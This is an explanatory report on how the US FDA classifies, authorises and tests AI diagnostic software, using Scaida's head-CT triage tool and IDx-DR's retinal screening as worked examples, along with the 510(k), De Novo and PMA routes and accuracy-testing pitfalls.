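# How medical regulators authorise AI diagnostic devices, and what happens after authorisation

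## What counts as an AI medical device and how its risk is classified

AI diagnostic devices are programs that analyse scans, photographs, heart tracings or other medical data to help clinicians find, identify or prioritise disease. Most do one narrow job. Regulators treat them as medical devices, a legal category that includes scanners and pacemakers, so a maker usually needs a regulator's permission before selling one. The US regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

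Scaida BrainCT-ICH is a fairly typical example. FDA cleared it on 25 November 2025 for mlHealth 360, a company in British Columbia. It analyses CT scans of adults' heads taken without contrast dye. The hospital's worklist application, which holds the radiologists' queue of unread scans, sends the images to Scaida. The analysis takes just under six seconds, according to *FDA Clears AI-Powered CT Triage Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Hall, 2025). Scaida classifies each scan only as showing suspected bleeding inside the skull or not. It has no screen of its own, so the alert appears in the worklist, and a radiologist decides whether to open that scan ahead of the others.

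The software's role is limited, according to the product summary that FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter. It does not identify which of five kinds of bleed may be present, and it does not remove any scans from the queue. Scans without a flag wait their normal turn, and a radiologist reads every scan in full.

### Device, intended use and indications for use

In US law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally* defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body, and that, unlike a drug, does not work mainly through chemical action or metabolism. The FDA gives an example in its guidance on decision-support software, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).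 A program that analyses an image of the retina to look for eye disease is a device, but one that analyses the same image to let an employee through a locked door is not, even if the two share most of their code.

Software can meet the definition on its own or as part of a machine. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) distinguishes software as a medical device, which serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device, from software in a medical device, which is integral to one. Scaida, which runs on an off-the-shelf server, is software as a medical device. An algorithm inside a CT scanner that removes noise from the image is software in a medical device. FDA's term "AI-enabled device" covers both, so a count of AI-enabled devices can include both kinds.

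Two further terms define what a maker may sell the product for. The intended use is its general purpose, which for Scaida is to help trained radiologists decide which head scans to read first. The indications for use specify the disease, the patients, the type of image, the equipment and the user. For Scaida these are intracranial haemorrhage, patients aged 22 or over, non-contrast head CT, and radiologists. (The U.S. Code provisions on devices for rare diseases likewise count anyone aged 21 or younger as a pediatric patient.) Makers often run the two terms together, and mlHealth 360 put both under one heading in its summary, but they are distinct. A version of Scaida for teenagers, or for MRI, would have the same intended use but different indications, while a version that told the radiologist the diagnosis would have a different intended use.

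### Three risk classes

FDA sorts types of device into three classes by risk, and a new product takes the class of the type it fits.

Class I devices are low risk and need only general controls, which apply to all three classes. Under these controls, the maker must register with FDA, list the product, run a quality system for design and production, label the product truthfully and report adverse events. Class II devices are moderate risk, and FDA adds special controls specific to each type of device. Most class II makers must also submit a 510(k), a filing that compares the new product with one already on the market. Class III devices are high risk, and the maker must normally win premarket approval (PMA), which requires direct evidence that the device is safe and effective. A new kind of low- or moderate-risk device with no comparable product on the market can go through a route called De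 Novo.

AI devices are classified under the same scheme as every other device. The Congressional Research Service finds that most have been placed in class II, as Scaida was. The special controls for Scaida's device type, set out in the federal regulations on eCFR, are fairly demanding on paper. The maker must describe the algorithm, its inputs and outputs, and its limitations. It must test, under a protocol fixed beforehand, whether the product provides effective triage, for instance by getting radiologists to urgent scans sooner. It must also test the software alone, on enough cases from important subgroups (such as different scanners or accompanying diseases) to estimate performance in each. The label must specify the intended patients and users and the compatible equipment, and warn of situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality.

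### What the user sees: CADe, CADx, CADe/x and CADt

Radiology software that looks for disease is called computer-aided detection, diagnosis or triage software. FDA has a separate class II category for each, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the software shows the radiologist.

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software marks spots that deserve a second look, for example by circling them on a mammogram, but does not identify what they are. The FDA category covers uses such as detecting breast cancer on mammograms, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental films.

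Computer-aided diagnosis (CADx) software gives the radiologist information about a lesion that has already been found, such as a score for how suspicious it looks. FDA's CADx regulation covers only lesions suspicious of cancer. Software that combines detection and diagnosis (CADe/x) shows both where a finding is and what it may be. Its category also includes fractures and other disease-specific findings.

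Computer-aided triage (CADt) software alerts the radiologist to a scan or moves it up the list, but it doesn't mark the image, so the radiologist has to find the problem unaided. Scaida is in this category. The lack of a mark is a legal condition, because FDA's description of the type rules out directing the user to a location in the original image. If mlHealth 360 made Scaida circle the suspected bleed, the product would no longer be triage software, and FDA would ask for different evidence. Makers of CADe, CADx or CADe/x software must show that clinicians read images better with it than without it, while makers of triage software must show that the triage works.

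In all four categories, a clinician is still expected to look at the image and make the decision, which is a large part of why the risk class is moderate. A program that read scans and issued final reports by itself would not fit any of them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the ROC curve

The maker tested Scaida's accuracy on 294 stored scans from three US institutions, and neuroradiologists decided which scans actually showed a bleed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the published summary.

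| | Bleed present | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 163 | 12 | 175 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 94 | 119 |
| Total | 188 | 106 | 294 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 163 of 188 (86.7%). Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged, here 94 of 106 (88.7%). The software therefore missed 25 bleeds and raised 12 false alarms.

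Both figures are uncertain because there were so few cases. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 81.1% to 90.8% for sensitivity and from 81.2% to 93.4% for specificity. The maker had aimed to keep both lower ends above 80%, and it narrowly succeeded. Under the standard formula that reproduces these intervals, two more missed bleeds or two more false alarms would have made it miss the target.

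A radiologist is likely to want to know how often an alert is right, which neither measure shows. In the test, 163 of 175 alerts (93%) were right. But nearly two thirds of the test scans showed a bleed, and the proportion may be far lower in an ordinary hospital queue. Suppose that one scan in ten shows a bleed, and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Of 1,000 scans, the software would flag about 87 of the 100 with a bleed and about 102 of the 900 without, so more than half of the alerts would be false.

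The summary also reports an area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, of 0.926. The software typically computes a score for each scan and flags the scan if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more bleeds but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random scan with a bleed scores higher than a random scan without one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is useful for comparing algorithms, but the radiologist uses the product only at the one threshold its maker chose.

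### Software that escapes regulation

Much of the software in a hospital is not a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act, signed on 13 December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition. One is software for administrative support, including billing, appointment schedules and business analytics (Shapiro and Newberger, 2017, *21st Century Cures Act Clarifies (And Somewhat Reduces) Regulation*). Congress also excluded electronic patient records, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle without reference to disease, and programs that only store, transfer, convert or display certain data.

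The most important exclusion for AI covers clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a health professional about a patient. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions. It must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system such as a heart monitor. It must work from medical information of the kind found in records, guidelines and published studies. It must support or provide recommendations to a professional, not a patient. And it must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

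Diagnostic imaging AI takes an image as its input, so it fails the condition on images and is a device even if it explains its reasoning well and leaves every decision to the doctor. FDA reads "medical image" broadly to include CT, X-ray, ultrasound and MRI scans, pathology slides, skin photographs, and even pictures not taken for a medical purpose if the software analyses them for one. FDA's examples of devices include image analysis software that distinguishes a stroke caused by bleeding from one caused by a blocked vessel.

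Whether software is regulated can therefore depend on the form of its input. Software that works from a radiologist's written report of a suspicious breast lesion may escape regulation, because the report counts as medical information, but software that finds the same lesion in the mammogram can't. Similarly, one blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, whereas the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is a pattern. FDA concedes that there is a continuum between the two.

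Software that works from text rather than images can also be a device. For example, software that takes a radiologist's reported findings and indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre is a device, even though it never analyses the scan. One of FDA's reasons is that a doctor in an emergency is unlikely to have time to check the advice. In such cases, the agency worries about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions.

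In January 2026 FDA revised its reading of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced much-criticised guidance from 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that some critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, had argued that the agency added conditions with no clear basis in the statute. The main change concerns software that gives one recommendation instead of a list of options. FDA still considers that a single specific output fails the condition on recommendations, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

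Some of FDA's examples show that small differences in what software does can decide whether it gets this leniency. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test gets it, but one that predicts an event within the next 24 hours does not. Software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation also gets it, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the draft. If the software also analyses the image to produce those findings, FDA applies full oversight.

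The effect of the updated guidance depends on the product. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who expects little effect on traditional radiology AI but identifies two uses on which FDA has reversed its 2022 position. Both views seem right, since nothing has changed for Scaida, but the change could decide whether the maker of a language model that drafts the summary of a radiology report needs authorisation. The leniency is also less secure than an exclusion written by Congress, because guidance does not bind FDA and the agency has already changed its position once in under four years.

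### How many AI devices there are

FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026), the most recent analysis, uses a copy of the list made in October 2026 and last updated by FDA on 4 September. It had 1,614 entries, with decisions from September 1995 to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 (2.5%) were De Novo grants and 21 (1.3%) were PMA approvals. Radiology was the lead review panel for 1,230 (76.2%). FDA authorised 18 of the listed devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025.

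Each of the 1,614 entries is an authorisation, and a product that returns to FDA in a new version gets a new entry. Alshahrani merged the repeats and counted about 1,195 distinct devices. Aidoc alone had 35 entries under six product names. About a quarter of all entries, 399, fall under the codes for imaging equipment such as ultrasound machines and CT and MRI scanners, where the AI typically sharpens the picture or takes a measurement and produces no separate diagnostic output. Triage software, Scaida's category, had 86 entries. The radiology share counts entries by review panel, an administrative label that may not match the specialty that uses the device. Lee and Youn (2026) point out in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* that emergency physicians or neurologists may act on a triage tool that the radiology panel reviewed.

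The list is also incomplete. The FDA explains on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that it finds entries mainly by searching for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, so it may miss a device whose maker describes it in other words. Devices whose summaries are published late are added in a later update.

Published totals therefore differ. Lee and Youn counted 1,430 authorisations to the end of 2025, as did Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*. Alshahrani used a later copy of the list and counted 1,433 for the same period, with four more for 2025 and one fewer for 2020 to 2022. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, combined FDA's database with a catalogue from the American College of Radiology and counted 1,357 by 5 December 2025.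 The totals differ by several per cent, but the first three studies all put the 510(k) share at 96.2%.

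## The three US routes to market

In US law, a new medical device starts in class III, the high-risk class, whatever its actual risk, and its maker needs premarket approval (PMA) to sell it. The other two routes avoid this default. If the device closely resembles an existing product, known as the predicate, a 510(k) clearance permits its sale and puts it in the predicate's class. If it has no predicate, the maker can file a De Novo request, which asks FDA to open a new category in class I or II.

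### The 510(k) decision

A maker must file its 510(k) at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. FDA reviewers then work through six questions, which appear as a flowchart in the agency's *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

| Step | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is the predicate legally marketed? | Go to step 2 | Not equivalent |
| 2 | Do the two devices have the same intended use? | Go to step 3 | Not equivalent |
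| 3 | Do they have the same technological characteristics? | Equivalent | Go to step 4 |
| 4 | Do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? | Not equivalent | Go to step 5a |
| 5a | Are the test methods acceptable? | Go to step 5b | Not equivalent |
| 5b | Do the data show equivalence? | Equivalent | Not equivalent |

A company with new software that, like Scaida, flags suspected bleeding on head CT first chooses a predicate, probably another triage product for brain bleeds. Any legally marketed class I or class II device can serve, including one that was on sale before the modern device law of 28 May 1976, one that FDA has moved down from class III, or one that came through a 510(k). A device cannot serve if it still requires PMA, if FDA has taken it off the market, or if a court has ruled it adulterated or misbranded.

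The company may name several predicates, for instance to show that FDA has already accepted each of two features the company wants to combine. But the device must pass the first four steps using a single predicate. FDA rejects what it calls a split predicate, so the company could not match its device's intended use to a triage product and its technology to a diagnostic product with a different intended use.

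At step 2 FDA compares intended uses, mainly by reading the proposed label. Different indications for use count as a new intended use only if they raise a safety or effectiveness issue that the predicate did not, or could make a known issue significantly worse. FDA looks most closely at a switch from diagnosis to screening, a new part of the body, a new patient group, or a move from hospital to home. In one of its examples, a surgical tool had been cleared for destroying heart tissue, and the maker then proposed it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. FDA knew that the tool could destroy tissue, but not whether this would cure the irregular heartbeat or whether the much larger pattern of scars would damage the heart, so the new use needed a PMA. FDA says that findings of a new intended use account for about 10% of all refusals.

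The review can end at step 3 if the new device has the same intended use and technology as its predicate, because the two are then equivalent. New devices are rarely identical to their predicates, however. The CT software would have its own algorithm and training scans, so its review would go on to step 4.

A "different question" at step 4 is one that did not apply to the predicate and is important for the new device. FDA gives a clear example from sterilisation. Hospitals test their sterilisers with spores that produce a colour or a glow if any bacteria survive. One new version used genetically engineered spores that glowed only if they carried enough of an added piece of DNA. Bacteria without it could survive and give no signal, and the hospital would assume the load was sterile. This failure was not a concern with the old test, so the new one was not equivalent. FDA rarely refuses a device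 at this step. Two triage programs with different algorithms usually raise the same question, which is whether the software flags the right scans fast enough to help.

In the last two steps, reviewers check that the test methods are sound and then look at the results. By law, FDA may ask only for the minimum information it needs to judge equivalence, so it starts with descriptions of the device, goes on to laboratory tests, and asks for clinical data if those are not enough. In 2014 the FDA office that reviewed most device types outside radiology and laboratory testing asked for clinical data for fewer than 10% of its 510(k)s. FDA tends to ask for more testing of diagnostic software. It warns that a change in how software analyses a patient's anatomy may require tests on patients, and the special controls for a device category can make particular tests compulsory.

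The consequences of a refusal depend on the step at which the device failed. If the device has no valid predicate, has a new intended use or raises different questions, it stays in class III, and more data will not change that. Its maker must apply for a PMA or, if the risk is low enough, De Novo. FDA typically states in the refusal letter whether it thinks De Novo is possible. If only the evidence fell short, the maker can run better tests and file another 510(k). Before refusing on this ground, FDA usually asks for the missing data and puts the file on hold until the maker answers.

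### De Novo and special controls

Congress created the De Novo route in 1997. At first, a maker could use it only after FDA had refused a 510(k) for the device, but since 2012 makers have been able to apply directly. A De Novo device has no predicate, so the maker has to show that the device's probable benefits outweigh its probable risks, given the controls that FDA would impose.

If FDA agrees, it writes a regulation that describes the type of device, puts it in class I or II and, for class II, lists the special controls. The first device can then serve as a predicate, so the next maker needs only a 510(k).

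The special controls apply to every later device in the category, so each one must meet them and also be equivalent to its predicate. The 1976 law gave FDA only one tool for class II devices, the performance standard. In 1990 Congress added special controls, which can include performance standards, patient registries, surveillance after sale, and guidelines on what data a 510(k) must contain.

Many later 510(k) clearances are for device types created by a few De Novo grants. Alshahrani found that 22 of the 40 De Novo grants on FDA's AI list had created product codes, the three-letter labels for device types, that later 510(k)s reused, 181 times in all. Nearly half of that reuse goes back to one 2018 grant, for software that alerts a stroke team to a suspected blockage of a large brain artery on CT. Since then, 27 manufacturers have used its code in 85 clearances. That grant created Scaida's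 category. The next most reused codes were for breast MRI diagnosis (21 clearances) and for finding polyps during colonoscopy (19).

The figure of 181 is probably too low, because it is a count by product code, and a follower can get a new code under an existing regulation. Innolitics' *April 2026* (2026) gives two cases from a single month that such a count misses. FDA cleared 3Shape's software for finding tooth decay and gum recession on scans of the mouth, with an earlier De Novo device as the predicate, and gave it a new code. It also cleared Anumana's software for detecting cardiac amyloidosis, a heart disease, in ECG traces, and gave it a new code under a regulation that another company's De Novo had created.

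### Premarket approval

A PMA application also needs no predicate. The maker must show a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for the people and conditions named on its label, when its probable benefit is weighed against its probable risk. The evidence can range from controlled trials to well-documented case histories, but isolated case reports and unsupported opinions do not count.

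Premarket approval (PMA) is for devices that support life, are important in preventing serious harm, or could themselves pose an unreasonable risk, and for which FDA does not know enough to write adequate special controls. A device that requires PMA cannot be a predicate, so a competitor with a nearly identical product has to file its own PMA with its own evidence. Four of the 21 PMA entries on the AI list were supplements to earlier approvals.

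### IDx-DR, a De Novo device in full

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx, a company in Iowa, built software to screen for it in primary care clinics, where there may be nobody trained to read a retinal photograph.

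A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to IDx's server. If the pictures are good enough, the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient does not and should come back in 12 months (Retinal Physician, *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*). No clinician has to look at the images. FDA had never authorised a diagnostic AI that worked this way in any field of medicine, so IDx had no predicate. It filed a De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and FDA granted it on 11 April. The company, now Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed the product LumineticsCore.

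The indications are narrow. According to FDA's decision summary, transcribed in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, health care providers may use the software to detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy in people aged 22 or over with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy. They may use it only with the Topcon NW400 camera. "More than mild" means level 35 or higher on the ETDRS scale (a standard research scale of severity) or macular oedema (swelling in the centre of the retina), in at least one eye. The label includes a warning that the software does not check for glaucoma or any other disease.

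The evidence came from a study that IDx paid for, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The study enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. The operators had never photographed an eye and got four hours of training. An outside contractor locked the software before the study began and held the images and results, so IDx had no access to them until the data were final.

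On the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wide-field stereo photographs, which cover more than twice as much of the retina, and an OCT scan, which shows its thickness. These went to a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Three experienced readers graded each set of photographs without knowing the software's result, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

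Of the 900 people, 892 completed every procedure. The reading centre could not give a full grade for 40 of them, and the software gave no usable result for another 33, which left 819 for the analysis. The software correctly flagged 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly gave a negative result for 556 of the 621 without it, a specificity of 89.5%. Positive results were correct 73% of the time, and negative results 96% of the time.

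Partway through the study, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases. After they corrected for this, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%.

The paper reports that the system exceeded its targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The evidence for specificity is strong, since the whole 95% confidence interval, from 88.3% to 92.7%, lies above the target. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the data are quite compatible with a true value below 85%. The trial was designed to statistically rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and it did.

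To account for people who dropped out of the analysis, Abràmoff and colleagues calculated a worst case in which the software was wrong about all 40 people without a full grade. Sensitivity then fell to 80.7%.

The software's result looks better when compared with that of human doctors. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly found between 33% and 73% of cases when measured against the same scale. The software also caught everyone at level 43 or above, so the cases it missed were mostly milder. However, an almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images, a good deal higher than the product achieved in the clinic. According to the paper, sensitivity dropped because the reference standard used better photographs, the operators were inexperienced, and the study enrolled ordinary patients as they came.

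FDA put software that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy by itself in class II, the same risk class as software that only reorders a radiologist's queue. Its reasoning rested on the disease. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a case missed this year will probably be caught at a later screening. A false alarm sends the patient to an eye specialist, whom people with diabetes are supposed to see once a year anyway. The same error rates would be much harder to accept in software that looked for strokes.

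**The special controls.** FDA created a new category, the retinal diagnostic software device, and largely turned what IDx had done into what every follower must do. The maker has to:

- document the algorithm, the image quality it needs, its cybersecurity and its response to failures
- report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, from clinical tests under the expected conditions of use
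- measure how much results vary between operators and cameras
- provide a training programme and test whether it works
- set out in a protocol how large a change to the device could affect its safety or effectiveness
- warn on the label that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that the patient needs follow-up care.

For the third of these, IDx had photographed 24 people ten times each, using three operators and two cameras. The software gave the same result every time for 23 of the 24, excluding five sets of images that it rejected for poor quality.

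The list contains no minimum sensitivity or specificity. The maker of a later device must measure its accuracy, but FDA judges whether the figure is good enough. The regulation also describes the category as using an "adaptive algorithm", although the version of IDx-DR tested in the trial was locked.

Later versions of IDx-DR were among the first devices to use the new category. The FDA cleared another IDx-DR submission in June 2021, this time through a 510(k) (FDA, 2021), and cleared IDx-DR v2.3 in June 2022 (*IDx-DR v2.3*, 2022). In November 2022, it cleared a competitor, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS, under the same regulation and product code (FDA, 2022). A device can join a category only if it is equivalent to one already in it, so the predicate for AEYE-DS was either IDx-DR or a device whose own chain of predicates leads back to IDx-DR.

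Later devices skipped De Novo, but the special controls still required clinical testing. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that Digital Diagnostics ran at eight primary care sites in 2023, for a version that works with a cheaper handheld camera and one photograph per eye. The handheld photographs have less contrast and cover less of the retina than the two per eye that the original version used.

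### How mammography software moved to class II

FDA can also move an entire category of devices to a lower class. The first radiology product on its AI list, a CADe system that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, reached the market in 1998. FDA treated such software as class III, so this product and any competitor over the next two decades had to go through PMA.

By the end of that period, the risk classes were no longer very consistent. In 2017 FDA granted a De Novo request for software that helps radiologists judge whether a breast lesion on MRI is cancer, and in 2018 it granted another for software that finds wrist fractures on X-rays. Both became class II, while software that only marked suspicious areas on a mammogram was in class III, the higher risk class.

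In 2020 FDA moved medical image analysers, the category for CADe software, from class III to class II with special controls. A device that FDA has moved down from class III can be a predicate, so competitors could now base 510(k)s on the mammography products that had each needed a PMA. Makers of new products still had to show, usually through a reader study, that radiologists read better with the software than without it. *Medical Devices; Exemption from Premarket Notification* (2025), an FDA notice about a company's petition to exempt experienced makers from some further 510(k)s, still lists medical image analysers in class II with special controls.

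### Predicate chains

A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, which may have been cleared the same way. FDA openly accepts this, and when it reviews a 510(k) it relies partly on its earlier finding that the predicate was safe and effective. For many predicates, that finding also came from a 510(k).

Small losses could add up along such a chain. If FDA accepted five programs in a row as equivalent, each catching two percentage points fewer cases than its predicate, the fifth would catch ten points fewer than the original predicate, though no single drop would have looked alarming. A fixed target, such as the 80% that Scaida's maker set for itself, prevents this, but the regulation for retinal software, for example, does not set one.

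The other worry is that the task a device performs can change from one clearance to the next. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter et al., 2023) traces the predicates of AI devices that FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had a non-AI device as their immediate predicate, and some radiology and haematology products had no AI predicate more recent than 2001. The AI's task also changed often between predicate and new device, especially in radiology, which the paper describes as a safety concern. Only a few recalls might have involved the AI component. That is mildly reassuring, but hospitals may not notice when software misses a finding, and a product with no recall may have had little scrutiny.

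A single 510(k) clearance can allow a large change from the predicate. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices* covers 27 US intensive care products, 24 of them cleared by 510(k). Most differed from their predicates in small ways, such as a better algorithm, an extra source of data or the exclusion of children. But three, including Aidoc's BriefCase triage software and a GE HealthCare product that checks the position of breathing tubes, had predicates for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image. FDA can accept this if the intended use is the same, the differences raise no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. However, the predicate's accuracy on another disease and another kind of scan is very weak evidence of how well the new product works.

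Long before AI, critics of the 510(k) argued that if the first device in a line had thin evidence, each later one can have the same gap, because its maker only has to match an earlier device. The usual example is the metal-on-metal hip implant. *FDA Issues Guidance on Substantial Equivalence*, published by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, cites it as a case in which reviewers did not fully appreciate how successive versions differed, with disastrous effects on patients.

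The heavy use of 510(k)s is also not unique to AI. Shapiro (2014), who defends the system in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, puts the 510(k) share at about 98% of all devices that need review before sale, slightly higher than the share for AI devices. Alshahrani likewise does not treat the high share in itself as a sign of weak oversight.

FDA's answer to the critics is that a chain of predicates does not replace evidence about the new device. In its 2014 guidance, the agency says that a standard 510(k) typically needs performance data and that very few rely on a description alone. Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026), all FDA staff writing in their own names, state in *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that the data must support the device's specific indications for use and show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate for those uses.

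This answer is largely right for software that looks for a named disease. AEYE Health had to test its own product on patients rather than rely on IDx-DR's results alone, and Scaida's maker had to test Scaida on stored scans. A maker whose predicate was for another disease still needs data on the disease its own product names.

The answer is weaker for the image-enhancing AI inside scanners. Delfino and colleagues acknowledge that many of these devices have very general indications, such as producing images of the body, and that their makers generally do not provide data on any particular diagnostic task. In a CT study the paper cites, three radiologists looked for cancer that had spread to the liver. They rated low-dose images reconstructed by AI slightly higher for quality than ordinary images at the standard dose, but found 136 of 161 tumours on the AI images and 159 on the ordinary ones.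 The lower dose may explain some or all of the loss, since the study changed both the dose and the reconstruction method, but a review based on how good the images look would not have detected it.

Good performance data show that a new device detects disease about as well as its predicate, but they do not show whether patients end up healthier if neither maker measured that. IDx-DR's trial compared the software with a reading centre and did not follow patients to see whether more of them kept their sight. The special controls that came out of it do not require later makers to do so either.

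## How diagnostic accuracy is tested before authorisation

The maker of diagnostic software, not FDA, tests its accuracy. The maker designs the test, runs it or hires a contractor to run it, and sends FDA the results. FDA's reviewers then judge whether the method was sound and the accuracy good enough. Makers often fall short at the first attempt. In April 2026 FDA rejected a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. One of the agency's reasons, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, was that over several years it had put on hold every 510(k) that it eventually cleared under one CAD product code, each time partly because of problems with the test methods or results. Many of those makers already had another authorised CAD product.

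FDA gives the fullest public instructions in two guidances. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) covers reader studies, and a companion guidance covers tests of the software alone. Both are recommendations and formally apply only to CADe software for radiology, but makers of the other CAD types go through much the same steps.

### Assembling the test cases

Most makers test on stored scans. The FDA also accepts tests on patients as they arrive, as in the IDx-DR trial, but this can be impractical when the disease is rare. If five in every 1,000 women at a screening clinic have breast cancer, a maker would have to enrol about 20,000 women to include 100 with cancer.

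With stored scans, the maker can include more diseased cases. DeepHealth tested its mammography software on 2,002 screening exams from 12 US sites, 259 of them (13%) with cancer, according to Innolitics (2025), which transcribes FDA's public summaries. That share is far higher than a screening clinic sees. Such enrichment does not necessarily distort sensitivity or specificity, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease and specificity only from those without it. The choice of cases within each group matters more, since including many large, obvious tumours raises sensitivity and including healthy patients with unusually clean scans raises specificity.

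As a safeguard, FDA suggests taking consecutive cases at each site, meaning every patient who meets the entry criteria, in order. A maker may enrich the set with cases that clinicians find hard, such as small polyps in a test of software for colon scans, but may not pick cases according to how well the software does on them. FDA suggests reporting results for an enriched set and a consecutive set side by side, because the consecutive set is closer to ordinary practice.

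Where the scans come from can also distort test results. If the cancers come from a specialist hospital and the healthy cases from a screening clinic with a different scanner, software that had learned to distinguish the scanners would score very well without recognising any tumours. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to justify combining data from several sites and to explain why any foreign data apply to American patients and practice.

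The test cases must also be separate from the ones used in development. The most obvious leakage occurs when the same scan is in both the training set and the test set, or when two scans of one patient are split between them. Leakage can also build up through repeated testing, when a team tests a version, looks at the cases it missed, adjusts the software and tests again on the same scans. The software gradually comes to fit those scans, even though none of them enters the training set.

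A rough calculation shows how much choosing the best of several versions can inflate a test result. Suppose a maker tests 20 versions of a device on 100 diseased cases, and each version would find 85% of such cases in the long run. If their results varied independently, the best version would typically find about 91%, so a maker that submitted only that version would overstate its accuracy by about six percentage points. Versions tested on the same scans tend to make the same mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the reported figure would still tend to be too high.

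FDA discourages reuse of test data for this reason, though it accepts that good cases are hard to get. A maker that wants to reuse them should:

- keep the developers away from the scans and show them only summary results
- draw each test set at random from a larger database that keeps growing
- limit how many times any case can serve
- log every access
- report results separately for reused and fresh cases.

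The last of these is a useful check, because software that does clearly better on the reused cases has probably been tuned to them.

### Deciding which cases are diseased

A test of diagnostic accuracy needs a reference standard, the method used to establish the correct answer for each case. FDA accepts several, including a biopsy, a laboratory test, a later scan, the output of another device, or the judgement of clinicians who review the case.

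For breast cancer, the standard is usually strong. According to Innolitics, the test of MammoScreen 4, a mammography product, required a biopsy for every cancer, a biopsy or follow-up imaging for benign findings, and follow-up imaging for negative cases. A radiologist's reading would not be enough. In its answer to Harrison.ai, FDA pointed out that a physician looking at a screening mammogram cannot definitively tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

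Other tests compare the software's results with experts' readings. For one dental product, Innolitics reports that the reference was the consensus of three endodontists, dentists who specialise in root canals. Scaida's maker used neuroradiologists. An expert panel that looks at the same scan as the software cannot detect a disease that the scan doesn't show, so the test measures agreement with good readers rather than with the patient's true condition. This standard is reasonable for triage software, because the radiologist who opens the scan after an alert cannot see more in it than the panel did, but it is weaker for software that offers a diagnosis.

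A standard can also fail because it is missing for some patients. Suppose 100 patients have cancer. The software flags 90 of them, and biopsies confirm cancer in all 90. Of the ten it missed, only two have a biopsy, for some other reason. If the maker counts only confirmed cases, sensitivity appears to be 98% (90 out of 92) instead of the true 90%, an error called verification bias. Following up the negative cases reduces this bias. The makers of MammoSightAI, a triage product for mammograms, required at least 12 months of clear imaging before they counted a case as negative (Innolitics).

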